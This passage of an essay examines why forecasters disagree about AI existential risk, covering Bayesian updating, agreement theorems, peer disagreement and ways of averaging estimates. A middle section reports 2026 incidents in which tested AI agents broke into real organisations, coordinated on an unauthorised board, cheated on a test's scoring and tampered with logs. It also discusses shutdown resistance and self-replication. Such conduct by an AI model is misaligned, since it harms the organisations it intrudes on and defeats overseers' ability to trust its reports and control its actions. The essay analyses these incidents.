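No crux could have narrowed the gap much more unless the two sides disagreed more about the next few years. Each person's present estimate is already the average of the estimates they might hold after learning the answer, weighted by how likely they think each answer is. If Blake and Yael had given the finding the same probability, the expected gap would therefore have stayed at 22.7 points. It shrinks only because Blake thinks the finding less likely than Yael does, and the compromise figure gives Blake's opinion some weight. Most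 of their disagreement is about what happens after 2030, and a question answered by then can't settle that.

The concerned participants disagreed about what the finding would mean. One would raise their estimate by ten percentage points because dangerous AI would seem closer. Another would worry slightly less, because an evaluator that could reveal such behaviour by 2030 would be doing its job well. A sceptic expected the finding to make people work harder on safeguards, and pointed out that an AI system might barely meet the criteria.

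All these forecasts share a weakness, which is that people may interpret the same wording differently. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous may read "resists shutdown" and picture a system defying a government, while a sceptic pictures a technicality in a laboratory. The two could then give very different answers even if they would react in the same way to the same event. The study also did not ask how people would react to several surprises at once, which might change their views much more than any single event.

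### Asking experts for warning signs

Between May 2022 and October 2023, McCaslin and colleagues tried a different way of finding good questions. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each interviewee estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They then named an event that was at least 10% likely by a date such as 2030 and would raise their estimate a lot. Assuming that event had happened, they named another for 2050, and often a third for 2070. These answers form a conditional tree, a chain of events with a new estimate of the risk at each step.

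The researchers wrote 75 forecasting questions from these interviews and asked eight superforecasters to rate them. They compared 13 of the questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the popular ones, and those with answers by 2030 were on average nine times as informative.

The most informative question was whether AI would kill more than a million people before 2050 and governments would fail to respond adequately. It provided 6.3% of the maximum information. The second most informative, at 3.6%, was whether AI systems would shut people out of ordinary life by 2030, for instance by freezing the assets of 1% of a country's population for over a year. The most informative of the popular questions, whether OpenAI would solve superintelligence alignment, provided under 0.3%.

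The question of whether revenue from deep learning, the method behind modern AI, would double every two years until 2030 did well this time, providing 1.7%. So economic evidence can be useful, but people can learn much more about AI from AI revenue than from national growth.

The superforecasters preferred questions about concrete harm, whereas the experts also valued questions about whether developers had aligned advanced systems. The 2023 debate showed a similar split. On average, even the events that experts had picked because they would be alarming slightly less than doubled their estimates. The samples were small, most of the experts were already worried, and people on forecasting platforms don't choose questions for what they reveal about extinction. The study is stronger evidence that interviews can produce useful questions than that these particular questions are the right ones.

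### The break-ins of 2026

Three years after the debate, AI agents began breaking into real systems during tests. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills attacked Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. Greenblatt (2026), who took part in the investigation, summarises it. About 1,200 agents in separate test environments used the board. Within four hours they found a way to cheat on the whole test. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept it, and tried to tamper with logs.

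Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that its Claude models had got into the systems of three organisations. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the company found a fourth case in September and no more after searching 481 million transcripts. Anthropic explains that testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected it to the real internet. The UK AI Security Institute found a separate case in its own tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that in this case testers had given a Claude model internet access on purpose, and it took a series of unauthorised actions.

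These incidents sound like what the best crux was about, but they don't meet its criteria. By the end of 2030, METR or a similar organisation has to conclude that leading AI models can do all of the following, in real conditions or a close simulation:

1. make detailed, workable plans for copying themselves without direct human help;
2. obtain the resources they need to run and replicate;
3. resist attempts to shut them down outside a controlled environment.

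The break-ins are most relevant to the second criterion, since agents gained access to computers they had no right to use. They are weak evidence on the first, because the OpenAI agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored and to cheat on it, which doesn't show whether they could copy themselves. The third criterion is surviving once people try to stop the agent, which is different from escaping a test. A METR report on rogue AI is mildly reassuring about this. SuanNi's *Can AI Go Rogue?* summarises the report as finding that agents could secretly start small unauthorised operations, but that these would not withstand a thorough investigation.

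The third criterion is also vague. A system might meet it by renting servers from several companies and starting a new copy of itself whenever someone deletes one, or it might have to hide inside a secure data centre. The first is much easier, so two evaluators could look at the same system and disagree about whether it qualifies.

The incidents come closer to a "yes" on another of the study's questions, which is whether an AI system that cost at least $10 million will seek power and developers will then try to disable or destroy it. Hacking on the system's own initiative counts as seeking power. Ending a test or repairing its set-up probably wouldn't count as trying to disable or destroy the system. Even if it did, the sceptics' median estimate would only double to 0.2%, while the concerned group's would rise to 30%.

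In September 2026, AI seems to have solved one of a list of famous mathematical problems, which included the unsolved Millennium Prize problems. Both groups had thought this unlikely by 2030. Going by their answers in 2023, it should hardly change either group's view of the risk. AI can therefore progress much faster than people expect without settling their dispute.

### Has anyone changed their estimate?

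Worried and sceptical readers can both find support in Anthropic's assessment of its own four cases. Anthropic judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Someone who expects AI to pursue its goals whatever the consequences can take this as an early example. A sceptic can reply that human error connected the models to the internet, that the models ran without their usual safeguards, and that Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in those cases.

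The OpenAI incident is harder to blame on a faulty setup, because the agents coordinated with one another and tried to tamper with logs. But people noticed, and at least one agent called the activity malicious and declined to take part.

Liam Robins is one of the few commentators who published estimates before and after the incidents. The incidents pushed his estimate both up and down, and most of its sharp rise in August came from a change in how he calculated it.

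News outlets quoted Evan Hubinger and Yann LeCun on the risk in September, but their remarks don't show whether the incidents had changed their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel can't show this either, because its latest estimates of catastrophe date from May and June, before the break-ins. The best test would be to ask the same 22 people the original questions again.

Further investigation might make the incidents more informative. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to establish whether agents deceived people, whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs caused the behaviour. If developers could trace the behaviour to one training run and reliably remove it, worried people would have a reason to lower their estimates. If the behaviour kept returning in new forms, or investigators found that agents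 would do much worse things, sceptics would have the kind of real-world demonstration they asked for in 2023.

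## Should people who share their evidence and arguments end up agreeing?

Even evidence that both sides took seriously could leave them far apart. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability after learning something new, shows why. In terms of odds, it is:

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\neg H \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \neg H)} \times \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)}$$

H is the hypothesis that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and E is the new evidence. The first fraction is a person's odds of H after learning E (their posterior), the middle one is the likelihood ratio, and the last is their odds before learning E (their prior).

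At the end of the 2023 debate, the median sceptic put the risk at 0.12% and the median concerned participant put it at 20%. Those are odds of about 0.0012 and 0.25, which differ by a factor of 208. If two people with these estimates agree on the likelihood ratio, they multiply their odds by the same number, so the factor stays at 208 however much evidence they see. The gap in percentage points changes a great deal:

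| Likelihood ratio of the evidence | Sceptic | Concerned participant | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 (strong evidence of safety) | 0.0012% | 0.25% | 0.25 points |
| 1 (no evidence) | 0.12% | 20% | 20 points |
| 100 | 10.7% | 96.2% | 85 points |
| 10,000 | 92.3% | 99.96% | 8 points |

Evidence 100 times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not would make both people much more worried, but it would also widen the gap between their estimates from 20 to 85 percentage points. Someone looking only at the percentages might conclude that the evidence had increased their disagreement. Raising both estimates above 99% would require 17 independent findings, each twice as likely if the danger is real.

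A good argument is evidence for its conclusion only if a person would be less likely to hear an argument that good when the conclusion is false. Someone who thinks clever people can argue well for almost anything will give most arguments a likelihood ratio close to 1. The sceptics in the debate distrusted long theoretical arguments, so they could fully understand the case for danger and hardly change their estimates.

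### How one observation can push people apart

People may also disagree about the likelihood ratio. Suppose AI agents break into a company during a test, and people stop them within days. The concerned person thinks this was 60% likely if a catastrophe is coming and 30% likely if it isn't. The sceptic thinks people would probably have failed to stop the agents in a world heading for catastrophe, so gives 20% and 40%. The concerned person's odds of catastrophe double, which brings their estimate to 33%, while the sceptic's odds halve, which brings theirs to 0.06%. The ratio between their odds grows from 208 to 832.

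Two people can see the same evidence and end up further apart without either breaking a rule of probability. Nielsen and Stewart prove in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* that evidence pushes two people's estimates further apart in opposite directions exactly when the person with the higher estimate thinks the evidence is more likely if the claim is true than if it is false, and the other person thinks the reverse. In their example, two polling experts learn who won each party's primary. One thinks the first party has picked its weaker candidate and lowers their estimate of its chance of winning the election from 42% to 33%. The other thinks it has picked its stronger candidate and goes from 58% to 67%.

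Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, trace such cases to a further fact that determines what the evidence means. Two people glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and agree that white is winning. One concludes that Smith is the better player and the other that Jones is, because they disagree about who is playing white. They could settle this by asking. With AI, the missing fact is how a dangerous system would behave in the years before a catastrophe, which nobody can look up.

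Jern and colleagues also discuss an experiment by the psychologist Scott Plous that resembles the dispute over the AI break-ins. Supporters and opponents of nuclear power read the same description of a real breakdown that staff had safely contained. Supporters became more certain that nuclear power was safe, and opponents more certain that it wasn't. Both groups could have reacted this way without bias if the supporters believed that breakdowns are inevitable and a safe plant is one that contains them, while the opponents believed that a safe plant doesn't break down. Jern and colleagues don't claim that the participants thought this way, only that the results can't rule it out.

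They also simulated people with randomly chosen beliefs in the three kinds of situation where rational people can diverge. Divergence was uncommon but not extremely rare, occurring in about 5% to 12% of cases.

There is a limit to how much this can excuse. Dorst, in *Rational Polarization*, points out that on standard Bayesian assumptions it is irrational to polarise in a direction you could have predicted, because a person's possible future estimates must average out to their present one. (Dorst thinks predictable polarisation can be rational, but only by giving up some of the standard assumptions.)

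The 2023 debate didn't push the two groups further apart. What needs explaining is why it moved them so little.

### Theorems that predict agreement

Some famous results suggest that rational people should converge. Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that if two people have the same prior, and their current estimates are common knowledge, those estimates must be equal, even if the two have different information. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end.

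The proof starts with the set of possibilities that the two people's common knowledge leaves open. Whatever the first person might have learned within that set, their estimate would be the same number, since otherwise it wouldn't be common knowledge. Their average estimate over the set is therefore also that number, and the same is true of the second person. Both averages equal the event's probability given that set, under the shared prior, so the two numbers must be the same.

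The theorem works because another person's opinion is a clue to what they have seen. In one of Aumann's examples, two people who know nothing about a coin's bias each see a different toss. The one who sees heads estimates a 2/3 chance of heads on the next toss, and the one who sees tails estimates 1/3. Once they hear each other's estimates, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

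If neither person knows how many tosses the other has seen, they may have to talk for longer. *We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) showed that two people with a common prior and a finite number of things they might have learned will eventually agree if they keep telling each other their estimates. A version of another Aumann example, with a four-sided die, shows how this can happen.

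Ann and Ben want to know whether the roll was either a 1 or a 4, rather than a 2 or a 3. Ann has learned only whether it was low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4), and Ben has learned only whether it was a 4. Each knows what kind of information the other has. The roll was a 1.

1. Ann knows it was a 1 or a 2, so she says 1/2. She would have said the same after a high roll, so Ben learns nothing.
2. Ben knows it wasn't a 4. That leaves three numbers, so he says 1/3.
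3. Ann already knew it wasn't a 4, so she says 1/2 again.
4. Ben now rules out a 3. If it had been a 3, his answer would have told Ann that it wasn't a 4, and she would have dropped to zero. He moves to 1/2, and they agree.

Ann and Ben could each have worked out the other's estimate before they spoke, but they still disagreed because Ben couldn't tell whether Ann knew his estimate. The example also shows that someone who doesn't change their estimate may be giving useful information. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis found that two people can repeat the same conflicting estimates any number of times before suddenly agreeing.

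Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis also showed that such cases are extremely rare. In almost all cases, people who hear each other's estimates once reach the answer they would have reached by pooling their information. The rare exceptions are therefore not a reason to assume that the AI risk debaters just needed a few more rounds.

Aumann's theorem concerns people with the same prior and different information. The statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins considered the reverse in 1962. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture on their theorem, explains that two people with different priors who watch the same endless stream of data will come to make the same predictions about the rest of it, as long as neither rules out anything the other thinks possible.

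QuantEcon illustrates the idea with two people who are watching a coin. One starts out expecting heads 11% of the time and the other 89%. After 600 flips of a coin that lands heads 65% of the time, their estimates are only about one percentage point apart. (Strictly, a different theorem covers a coin with one fixed bias.)

### Which assumptions fail for AI risk?

Few people share a prior about AI. The economist John Harsanyi argued that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. But his principle doesn't specify which prior they should share. For AI, one person may start from the record of new technologies and another from what happened to large mammals as humans spread, and the data don't favour either choice.

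Aumann was cautious about this assumption. He noted that people who respect each other's opinions often disagree strongly about probabilities, which might count against Harsanyi's view. He added that reconciling two estimates makes sense if people are indirectly exchanging information, but not if they started from different priors. The debaters in 2023 had spent eight weeks exchanging information directly, so most of their remaining disagreement probably came from different priors.

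People can make their estimates common knowledge by announcing them in front of each other. But Aumann adds that they must trust each other, and the theorem also assumes that each is sure the other reasons correctly. Ben learned something from Ann's answer only because he was certain she would have said zero after a 3. If he had suspected she was stubborn, hearing her repeat 1/2 would have told him much less. Similarly, people who suspect their opponents of bias learn less from their opponents' estimates.

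Blackwell and Dubins's theorem requires a continuing stream of data, but an existential catastrophe happens at most once. Tests of AI systems do provide a stream of related data, but the theorem guarantees only that people will come to agree about future test results, not about what those results mean.

*Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) examines what happens when people are slightly unsure how to read the data. Suppose inspectors are looking for a secret nuclear weapons programme. Radioactive residue at one site suggests that the programme exists, and residue at three sites is close to proof. But if the inspectors find residue in every building, they should suspect their instruments. More of the same signal can therefore weaken a conclusion, and people who trust the instruments to different degrees will stop believing the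 readings after different numbers of detections.

The same problem would arise if safety tests established beyond doubt that AI models misbehave 1% of the time. Suppose the concerned person thinks dangerous systems would hide their goals, so a 1% rate is equally likely whether later systems will be dangerous or safe. Their estimate stays at 20%. The sceptic thinks that rate is ten times as likely if later systems will be safe, so their estimate falls from 0.12% to 0.012%. Another million tests would measure the rate more precisely without changing either estimate.

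Acemoglu and colleagues prove that even a tiny amount of this uncertainty can be enough to prevent agreement. Each person may be almost certain of learning the truth eventually, and also almost certain that they will never agree. Their opinions can stay close for a long time, then separate as finer details of the data start to matter. The effect depends on the kind of uncertainty. In one standard case, disagreement persists if people think the data could easily differ a lot from what they expect, but disappears if they treat large surprises as vanishingly unlikely. People have good reason to expect large surprises with AI.

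So people who share all their evidence and arguments about AI should end up agreeing only if they also start from the same beliefs and interpret the evidence the same way, and most of the debaters did neither.

### Should people move towards an equally informed opponent?

Philosophers call two people epistemic peers if they are equally likely to be right about a question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) describes David Christensen's example of a disagreement between peers. Friends agree to split a restaurant bill equally. One calculates in his head that each person owes $43, and another, who is just as good at arithmetic, gets $45. Christensen thinks the first should now be about as confident in $45 as in $43. To favour his own answer, he would need a reason that doesn't depend on the disputed calculation, such as his friend having had too much wine.

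Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, also argues for giving a peer's conclusions the same weight as your own. Otherwise, you could conclude that you are the better judge just by counting your disagreements and assuming that the other person made most of the mistakes, which Elga considers absurd.

Two people with estimates of 0.12% and 20% who follow this advice would meet in the middle, but the middle depends on the scale. The average of their probabilities is about 10%. If the sceptic multiplies their odds by the same factor that the other person divides theirs by, they meet at 1.7%. Averaging the probabilities raises the sceptic's estimate 84-fold but only halves the other, so a sceptic could accept that both opinions deserve equal weight and still object to that method.

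Thomas Kelly defended keeping one's view when a peer disagrees. In 2005 he argued that a peer's opinion is evidence about what the original evidence supports, but not about the disputed question itself. On this view, two opposing opinions cancel out, and whoever judged the original evidence correctly can keep their conclusion. By 2010 he had accepted that an opponent's view should carry some weight, but he still thought the original evidence mattered. If the evidence supports 30%, and two people misread it as 70% and 90%, he finds it implausible that they become reasonable by agreeing on 80%.

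That is a good objection to averaging, and it applies to AI risk, where both sides may have misread the evidence in the same direction. But Kelly's advice is hard to follow, because it allows whoever read the evidence correctly to keep their estimate, and each side thinks it read the evidence correctly.

Christensen's advice is hard to follow too, because it isn't clear who counts as a peer. Superforecasters can point to their records and AI researchers to their years of study. Neither reason assumes that one side is right about the risk, but nobody has shown that either kind of expertise helps in estimating it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that people who have no idea which of them is better placed to judge should probably respond as if they knew they were equals. If so, neither side can ignore the other just because the other's expertise is unproven.

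Philosophers who write about disagreement between peers usually assume that both peers are competent. They compare them to two equally reliable thermometers, one reading 72 degrees and the other 75, whose owners have no reason to prefer their own. If nobody has tested either thermometer near this temperature, both owners should be less confident, but the average of the readings may not be close to the true temperature.

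Some claims seem too extreme to deserve any weight. Jennifer Lackey, another philosopher, imagines a colleague who denies that 2 + 2 = 4, and argues that she should doubt the colleague rather than the sum. A sceptic might feel the same about someone who is 99% sure of doom. Christensen replies that you can be extremely confident that a friend's ticket in a million-ticket lottery has lost, but if the friend checks the number and says it has won, you shouldn't conclude that something is wrong with the friend.

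How much weight the friend's claim deserves depends on how often people in that position make such claims falsely. People rarely think they have won the lottery when they haven't, but many have wrongly predicted the end of the world. A sceptic can therefore reasonably give a prediction of doom much less weight than a claim to have won the lottery. The sceptic would still need to judge whether today's AI researchers are more like people checking a ticket or like earlier prophets, which is part of what the two sides disagree about.

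Philosophers also dispute whether a body of evidence can support more than one conclusion. If it can, a sceptic and a worried expert might both be reasonable, and their disagreement needn't mean that either made a mistake. This would allow a range of estimates of AI risk, though probably not certainty that a catastrophe will or won't happen.

### Looking for confirmation when nobody keeps score

Karger and colleagues prefer a psychological explanation for the failure to converge in the XPT. They suggest that participants were boundedly rational, meaning they had limited time and attention and relied on shortcuts, and that they looked for evidence confirming what they already thought as the risk of embarrassing feedback on their accuracy became more remote. A forecaster who ignores unwelcome evidence about next year's benchmarks may look foolish within months, but will probably not live to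 see whether a forecast for 2100 was right.

Karger and colleagues report that people who were strongly worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones. This fits the idea that people guard against embarrassment, since they are less likely to be caught out on a distant forecast. The same people also overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk would be. This fits the idea that people look mainly for confirmation, which is likely to make them think that more people agree with them than really do.

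Both findings also have more innocent explanations. Someone who expects the danger to come from systems that don't exist yet would give ordinary forecasts for the next few years and alarming ones for later. People who know many others worried about AI may overestimate how common the worry is without having avoided any evidence. A fairer test would be whether the same people also make extreme long-range forecasts on subjects they have no stake in.

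Karger and colleagues remark that the lack of movement would be puzzling if participants had been Bayesians methodically weighing evidence. This overstates the difference between the participants and Bayesians, who needn't converge either if they have different priors or interpret the evidence differently. The lack of movement alone therefore can't show that participants reasoned badly, and the case that they were seeking confirmation has to rest mostly on the other two findings.

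Those findings concern the worried side, but sceptics get no more feedback than anyone else. The XPT's organisers can score forecasts of extinction by 2100 only if humanity survives, so the result can't embarrass someone who forecast one in a million. A forecaster who said 50% risks more embarrassment, because they may spend decades hearing that nothing has happened.

Motivated reasoning, in which people reach the conclusions they want to reach, could also affect both sceptical and worried people. Aumann mentions the psychologist Amos Tversky's suggestion that people may disregard information because it is unpleasant or doesn't fit what they already think. Ignoring unpleasant information would lower estimates of extinction risk, since few people want to believe in extinction. Ignoring information that doesn't fit their views would keep both groups where they started.

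Bias can be hard to distinguish from reasonable distrust. In a 1979 experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two invented studies, one finding that it deters crime and one finding that it doesn't. Both groups became more convinced of their original view. Psychologists long treated this as clearly irrational, but Jern and colleagues show that it could be rational if each group thought that most experts opposed its view and that this bias had affected their results. Similarly, someone worried about AI may attribute a reassuring safety result to the company's commercial interests, and a sceptic may attribute an alarming one to the interests of safety researchers. Each might be right, but someone who finds fault only with unwelcome results has reason to suspect their own bias.

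### Whose change of mind counts?

People also judge how reliable others are by whether they agree with them. Suppose someone thinks a stranger is equally likely to be a good judge, who is right 90% of the time, or a guesser, who is right half the time. The stranger announces that AI will cause a catastrophe. A listener who puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.12% should lower the chance that the stranger is a good judge from 50% to 17%, while a listener who puts the risk at 80% should raise it to 60%.

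This is a sensible way to judge a single stranger, but it can divide a group. *Knowledge through social networks* simulated people who judged their sources this way. The habit sometimes made them more accurate, but when outside evidence was less reliable, it also split populations that had started with identical beliefs, and the split was worse in larger networks.

The effect may help explain why, in the 2023 debate, a highly informative crux for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think the reason was probably informational influence, where people take a trusted peer's change of mind as a sign of important new information, rather than normative influence, where they defer to their peers. They leave separating the two to future work.

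If they are right, participants were already following something like Elga's advice, but only within their own group. That is reasonable if the group contains the better judges, but otherwise each side will keep ignoring the people most likely to notice its mistakes.

Even informational influence can mislead people about how much evidence they have. Suppose five trusted colleagues become more worried, and each change of mind is evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2. If they reached their conclusions independently, the combined ratio is 32, enough to raise an estimate from 0.12% to 3.7%. If four of them were following the fifth, the combined ratio is 2, and the estimate should rise only to 0.24%. In a small community whose members read the same essays and talk to one another, the second case is probably closer to the truth. People can overcount evidence in the same way when their colleagues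 all remain calm.

Joining such a community can also change people's beliefs in a predictable direction. In *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, Dorst argues that this happens often, because people sort themselves into like-minded groups. A student who joins an AI safety group can probably guess that they will leave it more worried, and someone who joins a team of sceptical forecasters can guess that they will leave less worried. By the averaging rule, neither should give much weight to a change they could have predicted.

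Researchers could test how much of this is deference by showing some people a new finding without telling them how anyone had reacted, and telling others only that their peers had changed their minds. If the second group shifted their estimates much more than the first, and shifted back after reading the finding, deference would be the better explanation.

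## Can estimates that do not converge still guide decisions?

Governments have to decide what to do about AI while the estimates are still far apart. In 2024 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not use the estimates to make these decisions. They don't object to researchers forecasting AI risk or to companies using the forecasts. But they think a government that limits what people can do owes them an explanation, and that nobody can explain these numbers.

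### Three ways to justify a probability

In their view, a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic by citing past cases, reasoning from a theory of how the system works, or asking for trust based on a good track record.

Insurers can rely on past cases, but Narayanan and Kapoor think the cases forecasters use for AI, such as animal extinctions or the Industrial Revolution, provide no evidence about whether anyone can build superintelligence or lose control of it.

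Their example of a good theory is the one used to estimate the risk from asteroids. Nobody has seen an impact destroy civilisation, but scientists can extrapolate from thousands of observed small impacts to how often large ones occur. They can also use data from nuclear tests to calculate how big an impact would have to be to throw up enough dust to darken the skies and ruin harvests. Together, these estimates give the probability of such a catastrophe.

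AI has no equivalent. Some forecasts of when AGI will arrive assume that it needs about as much computation as a human brain, but even a correct date wouldn't show whether people could control it. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) argues that tracing the path from a hazard to a harm and estimating the likelihood of each scenario can reduce the uncertainty. This method can show where people disagree, as Carlsmith's six steps did, but those steps didn't make his reviewers' estimates converge.

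Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate the weakness of track records with two imaginary forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other rounds anything below 1% up to 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about 100 million forecasts to tell them apart reliably with a logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier score. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate tiny risks for a whole career without anyone noticing.

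### What forecasters reply

Defenders of forecasting reply that people who refuse to give a number still have an estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments not to restrict AI development, and predict that restrictions would probably increase the risk. That is also a forecast, but readers can't tell how large an increase Narayanan and Kapoor expect or how sure they are of it. Words are also easier to misunderstand than numbers. Philip Tetlock told a panel in June that a phrase like "a distinct possibility" can mean anything from 20% to 80% (Harvard Kennedy School, 2026).

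A series of forecasts can also show how a danger is changing. In mid-December 2021, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. They raised it to 45% by late January and to 70% on 11 February. The invasion began on 24 February. A rising p(doom) is harder to interpret because it may not reflect a growing danger. Liam Robins's estimate, for example, rose mostly because he changed how he calculated it.

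Governments also have to plan for other events without a clear reference class, such as a conventional war turning nuclear. Much of the value of forecasting them comes from working out what would happen first and how each step would change the danger. That is a good reason to forecast, but a weaker reason to base a law on the final number.

Another objection, from a reader of the 2024 essay, is that if nobody can justify an estimate of 10%, nobody can justify one in a million either, or be confident that restrictions are unnecessary. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked whether policies shouldn't also help if the risk is high.

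Narayanan and Kapoor look closely at reasons the estimates might be too high and set aside reasons they might be too low. They explain in a footnote that people who want to restrict freedom are using high estimates to justify the restrictions, so those people bear the burden of proof. That may be the right rule for a democracy, but it is not evidence that the risk is low.

Their position has since developed. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), they compared AI to electricity and the internet and rejected the idea that it is something like a separate species. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research and plan to test for it regularly, although in their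 first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents wrote.

Kapoor and colleagues still think that the speed at which people and organisations change will limit how fast AI transforms society. They want a range of defences against AI's risks, of which alignment is only one, and consider society's resilience the most neglected. A government could accept all this without deciding whether the risk is 0.12% or 20%, though it would still have to decide how much to spend.

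### Why averaging does not settle it

A government that did want to use the estimates might be tempted to average them. For the 2023 debate's final medians of 0.12% and 20%, the usual average (the arithmetic mean) is about 10%. The main alternative, the geometric mean of odds, is the square root of the two odds multiplied together:

$$\sqrt{0.0012 \times 0.25} \approx 0.0173, \text{ or a probability of about } 1.7\%$$

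The arithmetic mean is right when we know how likely each estimate is to be the correct one. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin to choose between two slot machines, one that pays out 1% of the time and one that pays out 49% of the time. The chance of a payout is 25%, the arithmetic mean of the two, so a bet that wins $80 on a payout and loses $20 otherwise makes $5 on average. The geometric mean of odds gives only 9%, and anyone who used it would turn down this good bet. But we don't know how likely the sceptics or the concerned participants are to be right about AI.

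The geometric mean has an advantage when forecasters are interpreting the same evidence and will learn more later, because the result is the same whether they combine their estimates before or after updating. Suppose they then see evidence that they all agree is 100 times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. The geometric mean rises from 1.7% to 63% in either order. The arithmetic mean comes to 92% if they average first, but 53% if they update first.

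However, the geometric mean is very sensitive to tiny estimates. If the sceptic said one in a million instead of 0.12%, the arithmetic mean would still be about 10%, but the geometric mean would fall from 1.7% to 0.05%. A single estimate of zero would make the geometric mean zero.

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in an essay contest on AI, shows how much the method of combining answers can matter. Its author asked 42 people about six steps similar to Carlsmith's, all assuming that someone had invented AGI. Multiplying the group's typical answers gives an 18.7% chance of catastrophe from out-of-control AI, but the essay's headline figure is 1.6%. The author ran 5,000 simulations, each of which multiplied together an answer picked at random for each step. The geometric mean of the odds from these simulations gives the headline figure, while their arithmetic mean is about 9.7%.

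Many of the simulated risks were low because one low answer affects a product more than one high answer does. Six steps at 60% each multiply to 4.7%. Changing one of them to 10% cuts the product to 0.8%, but changing it to 100% raises the product only to 7.8%. About half of the simulations gave a risk below 3%, and around 5% gave a risk of 50% or more.

Critics objected that 1.6% was too low to be fair betting odds. If the simulations represent worlds we might be living in, the 5% with a risk of at least 50% are enough to put the average risk at 2.5% or more. In its defence, the essay argues that the spread matters more than any average. It advises funders to find out whether the risk is high or low, because the two cases call for different strategies. That is sensible advice, but differences of opinion among 42 people don't necessarily show how the risk varies across possible worlds.

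The simulations also mix different people's answers as if the steps were independent, and they assume that a catastrophe requires all six of them. The same method would make survival look unlikely if it were applied to a list of things that must all go right for humanity to survive.

Any average also depends on whom the organisers invite. If nine people estimate 0.12% and one estimates 20%, the arithmetic mean is 2.1%, but if one estimates 0.12% and nine estimate 20%, it is 18%. Researchers can use election results to test which way of combining forecasts works best, but they have no such results for AI catastrophe. Averaging can cancel out independent errors, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that most forecasters may share the same biases. They also warn that future forecasters may start from medians that are already public, which would narrow the range of estimates without any new evidence.

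### Ranges, belief and plausibility

Some risk analysts give a range instead of a single number. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of an evaluator who puts the chance that a model will produce inaccurate information at between 25% and 50%, rather than at 40%. The width of the range shows how uncertain the evaluator is. A range covering all 22 final estimates in the 2023 debate would run from 0.0001% to 55%. It would reflect the disagreement but be compatible with almost any policy.

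*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes two other measures. Belief is the strength of the evidence for a claim. Plausibility is what remains after subtracting the strength of the evidence against it.

If you have seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, your belief that the next roll will be a star is 1/6, because you know of one star. The plausibility of a star is 4/6, because only two sides definitely have no star. If you had to give a probability, you might say 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 comes from the three sides you haven't seen.

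For AI, Lohn divides an expert's view into confidence that a catastrophe will happen (C), confidence that it won't (N), and ignorance (I), which add up to 1:

$$\text{Belief} = C \qquad \text{Plausibility} = C + I \qquad \text{Probability} = \frac{C}{C + N}$$

The same probability can express very different states of knowledge. An expert with C = 0.25 and N = 0.75 gives a probability of 25% and claims to know everything relevant. Another with C = 0.001 and N = 0.003 also gives 25%, but knows almost nothing relevant and considers a catastrophe 99.7% plausible.

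Suppose one expert is 15% confident that there will be a catastrophe and another is 20% confident. To combine their views, an analyst has to decide what the other 85% and 80% represent. If they represent ignorance, neither expert has offered any evidence against a catastrophe, so its plausibility is 100%. The combined ignorance is 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68, which leaves a 32% belief that there will be a catastrophe.

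If they represent confidence that no catastrophe will happen, the analyst multiplies the experts' figures for each pair of outcomes:

1. both expect a catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03;
2. both expect none: 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68;
3. they contradict each other: 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.29.

Dempster's rule, a standard method, throws out the contradictory cases and rescales the rest. Belief and plausibility are then both 0.03 ÷ 0.71, or 4.2%. Yager's rule treats the contradictory cases as ignorance instead, which gives a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32%.

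These rules assume that the experts provide independent evidence. For experts who have read the same evidence, Lohn suggests a method similar to the geometric mean, and illustrates it with an analyst who considers each expert only 30% reliable and counts the other 70% as ignorance:

| What the analyst assumes | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| The rest is ignorance | 32% | 100% |
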